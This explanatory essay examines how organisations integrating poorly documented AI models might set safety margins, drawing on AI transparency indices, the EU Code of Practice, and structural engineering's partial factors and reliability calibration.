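# Setting safety margins for AI integration when model capabilities are poorly documented

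## What an integrator does not know about a model, and what a safety margin is

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between what people expect a system to withstand and what they allow it to face. Structural engineers have quantified these margins since the nineteenth century, and some of their codes require larger ones when the engineer knows less about the material, the ground or an old building. Integrators, the organisations that build another company's AI model into their own product or work process, face a similar decision about how much the model may do, usually with little information about when it fails. Whether engineering practice can help them depends largely on how engineers calibrated their margins, meaning what evidence or record of past success they used to set the size.

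An insurer might connect a bought-in language model to its claims system. The model reads the claimant's account, the repair estimate and the policy, then proposes a payment or, if the insurer allows it, makes one. Before relying on the model, the claims director would want to know its error rate on the insurer's own claims, such as how often it pays for water damage that the policy excludes. The director would also want to know which conditions make errors more likely, perhaps handwritten estimates or policies amended halfway through the year. Test scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the developer tested the model, so the director would need those details too. The director would also need to know about version changes, because the developer will replace the model from time to time, and a system that behaved well in March may run on a different model by June. The director can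 usually find some information about testing and version changes, though less than they need, and nothing about the error rate or the conditions that cause errors.

### What developers publish

The insurer has some information to start from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now commonly publish the results of their pre-release tests in a model card or system card, along with basic details about training and possible limitations. How much developers disclose varies widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose each of 100 items of information. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

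The testing results bear most directly on the claims director's questions. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their model can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, and a model trained on the questions can score well without being able to do the task. Only four companies published evaluations of risks at release. All 13 keep a public change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues point out that this can make it hard for a company building on the model to be sure it is using the right version.

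The average was 58 a year earlier, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, takes the fall as a sign that developers may be releasing models faster than they can document them. The fall is weaker evidence than the 2025 average itself, because 55 of that year's 100 items were new and only nine carried over unchanged. Some of the revised items were also stricter, and seven companies filed their own reports, down from 14. The scores describe flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, not those on sale in late 2026, so they are best read as a record of disclosure habits. Those habits vary a good deal. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, average 78 and all sell mainly to businesses, so an insurer that puts documentation first has suppliers to choose from.

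Most integrators do not choose models from the developers that score highest in the transparency index. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a customer database. Nearly all of them run on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, whose developers belong to a middle group averaging 36 in the transparency index. The researchers looked for eight items of public information on each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 fields. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Agents sold to businesses for automating workflows, the category closest to a claims system, had the highest share of empty fields, at 66%.

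A product's fields can be empty here even when the underlying model has been tested and its developer has published a long system card, because Staufer and colleagues recorded only information about the agent itself. But the insurer would be using the agent, whose behaviour depends on the tools, memory and instructions wrapped around the model as well as on the model. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card. For customers of HubSpot's Breeze, one of the case studies, the platform picks the OpenAI model automatically. HubSpot reports that an outside firm ran a penetration test, but gives neither the method nor the results.

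People who build with AI are more satisfied with transparency than one might expect from these figures. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people, including 94 builders, a group that includes both technical developers and product teams integrating generative AI. Of the builders, 53% said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 28% of end-users. This offsets the earlier figures only in part, because the 13 features in the survey included benchmarks, independent audits and stated limits on use, but not performance on the respondent's own tasks or changes between versions. A builder could be satisfied with every feature in the survey and still be unable to answer the claims director.

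### What the EU Code of Practice entitles an integrator to

European law gives integrators a claim to some of the missing information. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has since August 2025 required developers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation and to supply usage information to those who build on the model, whom the Act calls downstream providers. The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. It centres on a standard form, with boxes beside each entry showing whether the information is for downstream providers, national authorities or the AI Office, which is the Commission's own supervisory body.

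In the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the entries for downstream providers cover what an engineer needs to connect the model. They include a description of the architecture in about 20 words, a range for the number of parameters, the maximum input size, and the required hardware and software. The developer also describes the intended uses, the kinds of system the model should or should not be integrated into, and, in general terms, where the training data came from and how it was cleaned. Developers should provide all this without being asked. They give the account of the training process, the reasons for design choices, the main characteristics of the training and testing data, and the measures against bias only to the authorities, and only when the AI Office asks. No entry for any recipient requires an error rate, a test result or a known condition of failure.

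An integrator can also ask the developer for more information. Under Measure 1.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces in full, a developer that has signed the Code must answer if the integrator needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for its own system. The developer has 14 days to reply, barring exceptional circumstances. The insurer could therefore ask how the model performed on long documents, or whether the developer knows of problems with tables of figures. How much it would learn is uncertain. The information has to be necessary, and the chapter does not specify who decides that if the two sides disagree. Developers may also protect trade secrets, and the measure does not oblige them to run new tests.

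The chapter is somewhat more useful on changes between versions. Signatories must update the documentation when they update the model, and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. These records track changes to the entries in the form, but would not show, for example, that the new version has become more generous with water damage.

Coverage also has gaps. The Code is voluntary, and the signatories listed on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still provide the documentation under the Act, and have to show in some other way that they do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's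 enforcement powers start in August 2026, and models that were already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. An insurer running an older model may therefore wait a while for its documentation. Model providers owe this documentation only to whoever integrates the model. If the insurer buys a finished claims agent, the agent's vendor is the downstream provider, and the insurer depends on what the vendor passes on.

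The largest exemption from the documentation measures covers models that developers release under a free and open-source licence meeting the Act's conditions. It does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. Voluntary documentation does not reliably supply the missing information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 machine-generated inventories of models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and found that intended use, technical limitations and safety-risk assessments were often missing or thin. Many of those models are presumably small and obscure, so the finding is weak evidence about the few that a large insurer would consider. Even without good documentation, an integrator that holds an open model's files can run its own tests for as long as it likes, on a version that nobody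 else can change.

### Never measured, not disclosed, measured wrongly

*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), which scores developers' documentation for German public bodies, argues that without adequate information an adopting institution cannot independently evaluate the risks the provider has transferred to it. This is right, but "without adequate information" covers several different situations, and what the institution can do about it depends on which one it is in.

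An integrator lacks some facts because nobody has ever measured them. For example, even a fully open developer couldn't supply the model's error rate on this insurer's claims, because only the insurer has the claims. The insurer can measure it by running the model on a few hundred closed cases and comparing its proposals with what experienced staff decided.

Developers have other facts on record but have not made them public, such as HubSpot's penetration test and the entries that the EU form reserves for the authorities. An integrator can ask for these facts or make disclosure a condition of the contract, and there is some evidence that asking works. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. However, an outsider often cannot tell undisclosed facts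 from unmeasured ones. The agent index uses separate labels for "none found" and for a confirmed absence, and most of its blank safety fields are labelled "none found". Only four of the 30 companies sent the researchers substantive comments.

In the third condition, the integrator has a measurement, but it is wrong or measures something other than what the integrator needs to know. Overlap between training and test data inflates a score. Results from tests of a bare model may not hold for an agent built on it. A score can also be too low if testers make too little effort at elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model is able to do. The Code's safety and security chapter lists this among the reasons developers of the most advanced models must leave a safety margin. The insurer's own trial can also mislead, because closed claims from a quiet year will not show how the model performs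 in the week after a storm. This is probably the most dangerous of the three conditions for an integrator, who is more likely to ask about a missing number than to question a plausible one.

### Load, resistance and the gap between them

Engineers have a settled vocabulary for acting on incomplete knowledge, and most of it is based on two quantities, load and resistance. The load is what a part has to bear, and the resistance is the most it can bear before it fails. A designer who knew both exactly would need no gap between them.

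Suppose that a steel part fails at 300 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of 30 tonnes. A safety factor is a number by which the designer divides that resistance before relying on it. With a factor of 1.5,

permitted load = 300 kN ÷ 1.5 = 200 kN.

The same factor can also be stated as a requirement that strength be at least one and a half times the expected load. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the term to a handbook of 1858 and notes that in the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. A factor normally guards against one way of failing. The same part may need one factor against bending out of shape and another against fatigue, the slow cracking caused by repeated loading.

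A designer could also reach 200 kN by subtracting a fixed allowance of 100 kN from the 300 kN at which the part fails. This is an additive margin, like the minimum distance air traffic control keeps between aircraft. For a part that fails at 600 kN, however, the factor permits 400 kN and the fixed allowance permits 500 kN. The gap left by a factor grows with the quantity it protects, which suits errors that are proportional to size, whereas a fixed allowance suits errors that stay about the same. Hansson reserves the term "safety margin" for the additive kind. In the broader sense, the term covers both kinds and any other deliberate gap, including gaps that nobody can express as a number.

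So far the figure of 300 kN has passed as a fact. In practice parts from the same production line differ, and 300 kN might be the average of many tests, in which case about half of all parts are weaker. Engineers therefore often start from a characteristic value, a deliberately cautious figure that only a small share of samples, commonly 5%, fall below. If strengths follow the familiar bell curve with an average of 300 kN and a standard deviation of 30 kN, the characteristic value lies 1.645 standard deviations below the average:

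300 − 1.645 × 30 ≈ 251 kN.

Dividing by 1.5 now gives a permitted load of about 167 kN instead of 200, although neither the factor nor the part has changed. A safety factor quoted without the value it applies to is therefore an incomplete rule.

The scatter between parts is random variation. Testing more parts does not remove it, but it lets the engineer measure it more accurately, and a designer can then handle it with probabilities (later codes do so through the reliability index, which counts how many standard deviations separate a design from failure). The engineer may also lack knowledge, such as whether the delivered parts come from the same steel as the tested ones or whether the theory of how they fail is correct, and more of the same tests will not answer these questions. A language model presents both problems. It may give different answers to the same claim on two occasions, which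 is random variation, and repeated runs will show how often this happens. The integrator also lacks knowledge of whether next year's claims will resemble last year's, which repeated runs cannot provide.

Hansson lists five sources of failure that, on standard accounts, safety factors are meant to cover: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Only the loads and the material suit statistical treatment, and even they do so imperfectly. Test data are often too few to show which mathematical curve the strengths follow. The candidate curves are similar near the average but can differ widely for the very weak parts, which are the ones that break. The other three sources are mistakes in the theory or in its use. A margin can leave room for such mistakes, even though, as Hansson observes, it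 is hard to see how a calculation could be adjusted accurately for the chance that it is itself wrong.

### What an integrator can limit

An engineer who has to use an existing part cannot make it stronger but can limit the load it carries. An insurer with a bought-in model is in much the same position, and can limit the model's autonomy, its permissions, and the share of its work that goes unreviewed. Autonomy is how far the model proceeds before a person has to act. Staufer and colleagues describe it on a five-level scale, from a user who directs every step to a user who only observes. Permissions determine what the model can access and change. It might read policies and draft letters but have no access to payments, or be able to pay only up to a few hundred euros. People could review every claim, one in ten, or all those above a certain sum.

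The insurer can set these limits without knowing more about the model, but only if the product allows it. Two of the five browser agents in the index gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun. HubSpot's Breeze requires a person to approve actions by default, but the customer can change that when creating an agent. Agents that start automatically, for example when a database record changes, can run in the background without approval.

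## How building codes turn uncertainty into partial factors

An integrator who can limit a model's autonomy, permissions and unreviewed work still has to decide how tight the limits should be. Structural engineers faced the same problem in choosing the size of their safety factors, and for about a century they solved it by trial and correction. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) recounts that authors and codes disagreed about the value of the single overall factor, and that code writers adjusted it until they reached a level of safety that society accepted. For example, British engineers in the early twentieth century used a factor of 2.0 for the steel bars in reinforced concrete. In 1939, with steel running short, the British Standards Institution (BSI) cut it to 1.8 for parts in tension and 1.6 for parts in bending. After the war, engineers still found the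 lower factors reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

Engineers can calibrate a factor this way without probability theory if they have many buildings and enough time to see whether they stand up. But a single factor compares average strength with average load and ignores how much each varies. The geotechnical engineer Gordon Fenton and colleagues describe three systems that all have a mean factor of 2.4, even though one is 400 times more likely to fail than another.

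By the 1960s probabilistic models of strength and load were becoming popular, but a full probability calculation for every beam was too complicated for daily practice. Code writers therefore did the probability calculations themselves and gave designers a short list of partial factors, one for each main source of uncertainty. To check a design without calculating probabilities, a designer multiplies each load by its factor, divides each material strength by its own factor, and confirms that the reduced strength exceeds the increased load.

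### From scatter to a failure probability

The calculation behind the factors starts from the resistance R and the load effect S, which is the force or bending that the loads produce in the part. The part fails when R is less than S. Engineers know neither exactly, so they describe each by an average μ and a standard deviation σ. If both follow the bell curve and vary independently, the difference R − S also follows a bell curve, with an average of μR − μS and a standard deviation of √(σR² + σS²). Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the reliability index:

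β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²).

The failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The steel part used as an example earlier had an average strength of 300 kN and a standard deviation of 30 kN. Suppose that the load on it averages 125 kN, with a standard deviation of 40 kN. The ratio of the averages is 2.4, as in Fenton's systems, and

β = (300 − 125) / √(30² + 40²) = 175 / 50 = 3.5.

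The failure probability, Φ(−3.5), is about 1 in 4,300. A second part, made of a more variable material, might have the same average strength but a standard deviation of 75 kN. Its β would be 175/85, or about 2.06, and its failure probability about 1 in 51. It would be about 85 times as likely to fail as the first part, even though both have the same factor of 2.4.

These probabilities are only as good as the averages, deviations and curves that go into them. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) treats the probabilities as degrees of belief because engineers usually lack the data to read them as frequencies. This is one reason calculated failure probabilities remain contested.

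### The European targets

The Eurocodes are ten standards for designing structures across Europe. The first, EN 1990, contains the safety rules on which the others rely. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) reports that EN 1990 grades structures by the consequences of failure and gives each class a target β. The last column converts the 50-year target into a probability.

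| Consequence class | Typical example | Target β, one year | Target β, 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 (low) | farm building | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| CC2 (medium) | homes and offices | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| CC3 (high) | grandstand | 5.2 | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |

The two sets of targets are nearly equivalent. A β of 4.7 means a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million each year, which over fifty independent years adds up to roughly the failure probability for a β of 3.8.

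No code had a formal target before 1970. Vrouwenvelder lists the grounds on which committees have since set them: economy, human safety, the environment and calibration to previous codes. The economic argument has a simple form. Let X be a design parameter such as the thickness of a beam, C₁ the cost of each extra unit of it, C_f the cost of a failure and n the number of years. If the yearly failure probability falls with X as exp(−X/a), where a is a constant, the total cost is

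C = C₀ + C₁X + n·C_f·exp(−X/a),

and it is lowest when the yearly failure probability equals a·C₁ / (n·C_f). A failure that costs ten times as much therefore justifies a probability ten times smaller, and a structure that is expensive to strengthen justifies a larger one. The step from one Eurocode class to the next is in fact about a factor of ten in yearly probability.

When calibrating to previous codes, the committee instead starts from designs that society has long accepted, calculates their reliability index, β, and adopts the result as the target. The new code therefore retains what earlier generations learned through trial and correction, expressed as a target β.

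### Deriving a factor from a target

The target applies to strength and load together, but designers need separate rules for each, since the same concrete may end up in a warehouse or under a metre of snow. The condition that β reach its target can be rearranged as

μR − αR·β·σR ≥ μS + αS·β·σS,

where αR = σR / √(σR² + σS²) and αS = σS / √(σR² + σS²). These sensitivity factors measure how much each side contributes to the total uncertainty. The left-hand side is the design value of the strength and the right-hand side the design value of the load. For the steel part, αR is 0.6 and αS is 0.8, and at its β of 3.5 both sides come to 237 kN.

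The separation is incomplete because each sensitivity factor contains both standard deviations, as Köhler points out in *Aspects of Structural Safety* (2021). The Eurocodes avoid this problem by fixing αR at 0.8 and αS at 0.7 for every structure. The squares of these fixed values sum to 1.13, rather than the 1 required of true sensitivity factors, so the values are conservative over a wide range of cases. With a target β of 3.8, the steel part has a design strength of 300 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 30 ≈ 209 kN and a design load of 125 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 40 ≈ 231 kN. The part fails the check, which is the correct result because its β of 3.5 is below the target.

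The partial factor for strength is the characteristic value divided by the design value. Engineers often describe strength by a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve and the strength itself can never be negative. Let V be the coefficient of variation, meaning the standard deviation divided by the average, and m the median strength. For moderate scatter,

characteristic value (5%) ≈ m·exp(−1.645V)

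design value ≈ m·exp(−0.8 × 3.8 × V) = m·exp(−3.04V)

partial factor ≈ exp(3.04V − 1.645V) = exp(1.395V).

A material with V = 0.15 needs a factor of 1.23, and one with V = 0.30 needs 1.52. The median cancels out, so the same factor can apply to weak and strong grades of a material if their relative scatter is the same. But the factor understates the full effect of scatter, because the characteristic value also falls as V rises. The designer can rely on about 63% of the average strength when V = 0.15 and about 39% when V = 0.30.

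### The factors in use

Actual material factors only partly follow this formula. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists the main ones as 1.5 for concrete and masonry, 1.3 for timber, 1.15 for reinforcing bars and 1.0 for structural steel. Structural steel still has a safety margin despite its factor of 1.0, because designers start from a nominal strength that only about one sample in 10,000 falls below, instead of the usual one in 20. Steel beams are also, on average, 15% stronger in bending than the standard formula predicts.

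For concrete in compression, the formula for capacity adds more uncertainty than the strength of the material does. The material strength has a V of only 0.10 in the figures that Köhler and colleagues use, which by itself would call for a factor of 1.15. The formula has a scatter of 0.14 of its own, which the characteristic value of the material doesn't cover. Including this scatter in the design value brings the factor close to 1.5. An imperfect theory of failure is one of the five sources of failure on Hansson's list, and engineers can measure it here by loading test columns until they fail and comparing the results with the predictions.

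On the load side, BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002) gives recommended factors of 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the building's own weight, and 1.50 for variable loads, such as people, furniture, wind and snow. Suppose that a concrete column with a characteristic strength of 300 kN carries 80 kN of permanent load and 60 kN of variable load:

design load = 1.35 × 80 + 1.50 × 60 = 198 kN

design strength = 300 / 1.5 = 200 kN.

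The column passes. If the whole 140 kN were variable, the design load would be 210 kN and the column would fail. A single overall factor would give the same result in both cases.

### Calibrating a whole code

A factor derived for one part will be slightly wrong for most others. Köhler shows this with a beam that carries its own weight, which varies by 15%, and a load at mid-span, which varies by 40%. As the span grows, the beam's own weight causes more of the bending, so the total becomes more predictable. A single factor can therefore meet the target β of 4.2 exactly at only one span. With the best compromise, 2.20, short beams fall below the target and long ones exceed it. Changing that factor moves β in the same direction for every beam, whereas using three partial factors can also reduce the differences between beams. The best set of three cuts the sum of squared deviations from the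 target from 1.88 to 0.026.

The partial factors in such a set work only together and do not measure the separate uncertainties. For a six-metre beam, Köhler finds that a set with a small strength factor and larger load factors leads to exactly the same beam as a set with a larger strength factor and smaller load factors.

Calibrating a code applies the same procedure to a much larger collection of designs. The code writers choose a set of typical designs, give each a weight w for how common it is, and settle on probability curves for every load, material and formula. They size each design with a trial set of factors, calculate the β that results, and then look for the factors that minimise

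Σ w·(β − β_target)².

Köhler and colleagues built such a collection from 810 design equations, covering nine pairings of material and failure mode under different combinations of permanent load, wind, snow and floor load. Concrete beams in bending received 40% of the weighting and aluminium beams 1.7%.

### Whether designs meet the target

Before recalibrating the existing factors, Köhler and colleagues checked them against the 50-year target β of 3.8. The results depend on which of three rules for combining loads a country has chosen. The simplest rule applies the full factors to permanent and variable loads together, and gave a weighted average β of 3.74. The other two reduce one load or the other and use the less favourable result. They gave averages of 3.51 and 3.48, which correspond to roughly three times the target failure probability.

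Even under the simplest rule, the reliability index of individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to about 1 in 290,000 over 50 years. All of these designs comply with the code, but the least safe is about 2,400 times as likely to fail as the safest, a wider gap than in Fenton's example. Teichgräber therefore describes the partial factor method as meeting its target only on average, over the full portfolio of structures.

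Other studies found a similar spread but different averages. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) reports averages that generally exceed the target, with large scatter and a non-negligible share of designs falling short. In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues used the national choices of 20 countries and found values from 2.9, for a composite floor slab under Latvian rules, to 6.8, for a masonry wall under British ones. For the most common kinds of floor load, the values matched the recommended targets. The averages can be expected to differ because each study has to assume its own probability curves. Köhler and colleagues advise caution in interpreting their own averages and consider the spread a more robust finding.

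They also note that countries have used all three rules for about 20 years without any reported rise in failures. This suggests that none of the rules leads to gross under-design, but it doesn't show which average is right. Among 14,000 buildings, we would expect about one failure in 50 years at the target and about three at a β of 3.5. Detecting that difference would require following a very large stock of buildings for decades and excluding collapses caused by gross human errors, which the calculated figures don't cover. In *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*, Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee responsible for the standard, reports that its new text explicitly makes no allowance for such errors and leaves them to checking, inspection and quality management.

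### The second generation

When Köhler and colleagues let the load factors vary, the best set was 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for floor loads, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. With these factors, the standard deviation of the reliability index β across the designs fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Most of the improvement comes from giving floor, wind and snow loads different factors, since some are less predictable than others.

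The second generation of the Eurocodes nevertheless keeps 1.35 and 1.50. Formichi quotes three reasons from the background report, Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues' *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*. The theoretical basis of the optimised factors is open to question, the track record of existing buildings gives no urgent cause for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. The second reason carries a good deal of weight. Although a calculation called for much larger snow and wind factors, the committee relied on the record of roofs that had mostly stayed up for decades. Formichi, Landi and Croce acknowledge in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (2025) that the debate continues.

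The changes are mostly around the factors. Formichi lists two new consequence classes, CC0 at the bottom of the scale and CC4 at the top, and an explicit requirement of robustness, meaning that an unforeseen event should not cause damage out of proportion to its cause. The multiplier that adjusts load factors to the consequence class now appears in the main table of factors. A separate part, EN 1990-2, covers existing structures. National authorities are responsible for choosing target reliabilities, with 3.8 as the central reference value. Both generations are in use for now, and the UK will withdraw the first on 30 March 2028, according to BSI's *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards*.

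Engineers have practised formal calibration since the 1970s, but Slobbe (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, finds that the Eurocode committees for particular materials still do not generally use it, probably because they see it as too complex.

### What calibration consumes

Every quantity in the derivation depends on evidence. Engineers estimate V by breaking samples, and the scatter of a formula by loading whole members to failure. The characteristic value of a wind or snow load has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year, and estimating it takes decades of weather records. Setting the weights requires knowing what people build and how often. The target is based partly on structures that were built under earlier codes and that the public found safe enough. Even in this field, the JCSS's *Probabilistic Model Code*, a collection of standard probability models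 for structural engineers, acknowledges that some people would stay with traditional codes because they consider the data insufficient.

Structural engineers can meet most of these demands because they build similar things many times. They can learn about thousands of columns elsewhere by crushing a cube of concrete in one laboratory, and a factor that took years to calibrate stays useful because concrete changes slowly. When engineers know less than usual about a site or building, some codes adjust the factor, but they start from a value already tested in ordinary cases.

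The insurer with a bought-in claims model could collect some of the same inputs. Closed claims could serve as test samples and several years of claims files, including the weeks after storms, as load records. The insurer could base a target on past practice by working out how often its own staff pay claims wrongly and how much this costs. But it lacks a population of similar structures. It has one system, the developer may replace the model inside it within months, and a few hundred trial claims give little information about an error that occurs once in 14,000.

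## The proposal to replace safety factors with calculated failure probabilities

Code writers derive partial factors from a target failure probability, but the designer sees only the factors. A designer with a computer could instead calculate each design's failure probability directly and change the dimensions until the design meets the target. Some engineers have argued for decades that codes should work this way. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that strength and load both vary, so their ratio has a spread of values, and no single value means much. On this view, the failure probability is the only rational measure of safety.

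*Structural Reliability Methods* (Ditlevsen and Madsen, 2005) reprints a 1989 proposal for such a code. The designer describes every uncertain load and strength by a probability curve, allows for errors in the formulas, and calculates the reliability index, β. The code sets the minimum β, which depends on the building's use and on how much warning a failure would give. It also prescribes standard curves for designers who have no good reason to use others.

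Much of the proposal's appeal is economic. Designs that comply with the Eurocodes vary widely in reliability. By calculating failure probabilities directly, a designer would see which designs fall short of the target and how much material could be removed from the others while still meeting it. Teichgräber estimates that the European Union uses 1.2 to 1.4 billion tonnes of building materials a year, about three tonnes per inhabitant, so even small savings per building would add up.

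### Elishakoff's argument

Elishakoff (2001) argues in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, a report for NASA, that safety factors make sense only in probabilistic terms. He objects that engineers choose the factor's value ad hoc, and suspects that the factor also serves design companies as a kind of "personal insurance".

A required reliability supplies the missing number. In the simplest case, the strength is known exactly and the load follows a bell curve with a coefficient of variation V. The safety factor, here the ratio of strength to average load, is then

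1 + β·V.

For a β of 3.8, the required safety factor is 1.19 if the load varies by 5% and 1.76 if it varies by 20%. In one of Elishakoff's examples, strength and stress both vary, and the safety factor is 1.67. About one part in 20 still fails because the stress varies by a third. A designer who knew only the safety factor could not tell that the failure rate was this high.

The method also applies to a part that can fail in several ways. If engineers choose a separate factor for each kind of failure, the part may end up too strong against one and too weak against another. Elishakoff would take one factor that engineers already accept, calculate the reliability it gives, and derive the other factors from that reliability. He therefore keeps safety factors, but only if they are derived from a reliability, because otherwise, he writes, they remain factors of "theoretical ignorance".

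### Dangers without a meaningful probability

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. Probabilistic analysis helps them set priorities and judge the effect of safety measures. In most applications, however, too much is uncertain for the analysis to give an objective failure probability, and engineers still need safety factors for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

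One of Hansson's examples of such dangers is that drivers whose cars have better brakes have been known to drive faster or brake later, a reaction the designers could not have quantified beforehand. He also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, on which lifeboats are calculated to cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

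Supporters of the probabilistic approach reply that a degree of belief is enough for the calculation. An engineer who is unsure whether a new alloy cracks in the cold can assign a probability to that and include it. Vrouwenvelder holds that this approach should in principle account for all the uncertainties. Ditlevsen and Madsen treat the calculated reliability as a measure of both the structure and the quality of the engineer's knowledge, so it can rise even after bad news if the news removes enough doubt.

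The reply works for dangers that the engineer can name, but not for those that nobody has thought of. Vrouwenvelder acknowledges that engineers in practice still add other safeguards, such as designing for robustness. But safety factors have a similar weakness, because extra strength helps against an unforeseen danger only if the danger amounts to a somewhat higher load or a somewhat weaker part. Hansson's lifeboats are a separate barrier, which would work even if the hull failed completely. Lacking a probability also gives an engineer no basis for choosing between a factor of 1.5 and one of 3.

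### The weakest parts

Even for strength, which engineers can test, the calculated probability may depend mostly on an assumption. Suppose a type of part has an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the load on it is known exactly. The table compares three curves with this average and standard deviation. The third, the Weibull curve, is a common choice for brittle materials.

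| Assumed curve | Strength that 5% of parts fall below | Load allowed at β = 3.8 | Load allowed by a safety factor of 1.5 on the 5% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 67 | 24 | 45 |
| Lognormal | 71 | 46 | 47 |
| Weibull | 65 | 21 | 43 |

For the normal curve, the load at β = 3.8 is 100 − 3.8 × 20 = 24. For the lognormal curve, the conversion formulas in Ditlevsen and Madsen's proposal give a median of 98.1 and a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.198, so the load is 98.1 × exp(−3.8 × 0.198) ≈ 46.

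The curves nearly agree at the 5% level, and an ordinary series of tests would not show which is right. Among 50 test pieces, an engineer should expect two or three below 67 if the normal curve is correct and one or two if the lognormal is. At β = 3.8, however, the lognormal curve allows almost twice the load. If the designer allows 46 and the normal curve is correct, the failure probability is about 1 in 290 instead of 1 in 14,000. To confirm the target by experiment alone with just 95% confidence, an engineer would have to load about 41,000 parts without a single failure.

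Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979), in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, describe this arbitrariness as one limit on the use of probabilistic methods in design. They find it particularly severe when the required reliability is high and information is scarce. The same combination arises when people extrapolate from AI test results to much higher success rates.

Ruling out curves on physical grounds does not settle which one to use. Strength cannot be negative, but the normal curve gives negative strengths a small probability, and Faes (2025) warns that assuming normality for such quantities can make the calculated tails unreasonably heavy. Ditlevsen and Madsen's proposal makes the lognormal curve the standard for strength, but the Weibull curve also excludes negative strengths, and it allows even less load than the normal curve. The choice of curve matters far more than the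 calculation errors that codes limit. The JCSS model code, in its chapter *Reliability*, allows an approximate calculation to overestimate β by at most 5% of the target, which is 0.19 for a target of 3.8. A designer who wrongly assumes the lognormal curve for this part overestimates β by 1.1.

Another answer is to assume no particular curve. Elishakoff (2004), in *Safety Factor in Light of the Bienaymé-Markov and Chebychev Inequalities*, concedes that engineers often lack the probability curves they need to relate a factor to a reliability. The inequalities in the title hold whatever the curve. Under one version, at most 1/(1 + k²) of parts lie k or more standard deviations below the average. A strength of zero is five standard deviations below the average of 100, so at most 1 part in 26 has no strength. An engineer who knows only the average and the standard deviation can't rule out that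 the share is that high, and therefore can't be certain that any load, however small, will meet the target.

Elishakoff has been open about these problems. In *Essay on reliability index, probabilistic interpretation of safety factor* (1991), published ten years before the NASA report, he documented how sensitive a calculated reliability can be and recommended non-probabilistic models as a complement when information is limited. In *Non-Probabilistic Factor of Safety* (2004), he complained that analysts overlook such difficulties or push them "under the rug".

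### What a failure would have to cost

Designing to a target failure probability requires choosing the target, and the economic argument can be used to set it only if the cost of a failure is known. In *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* (1997), Ditlevsen applies the argument in reverse by assuming that an accepted design is the cheapest overall and calculating what a failure would have to cost for that to be true. Two probabilistic formats that are about equally justifiable can imply failure costs that differ by several orders of magnitude.

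In the cheapest design, the last bit of added strength costs as much as it saves in expected failure costs. The implied cost of a failure therefore depends on how fast the calculated failure probability falls as the part gets stronger, and that rate depends on the assumed curve. Suppose that engineers have always loaded the part with an average strength of 100 to 46, and that strengthening it raises the average and the scatter in proportion. The lognormal curve then implies a failure cost about 17 times as high as the normal curve does. If they have always loaded it to 24, the ratio is about 16 million.

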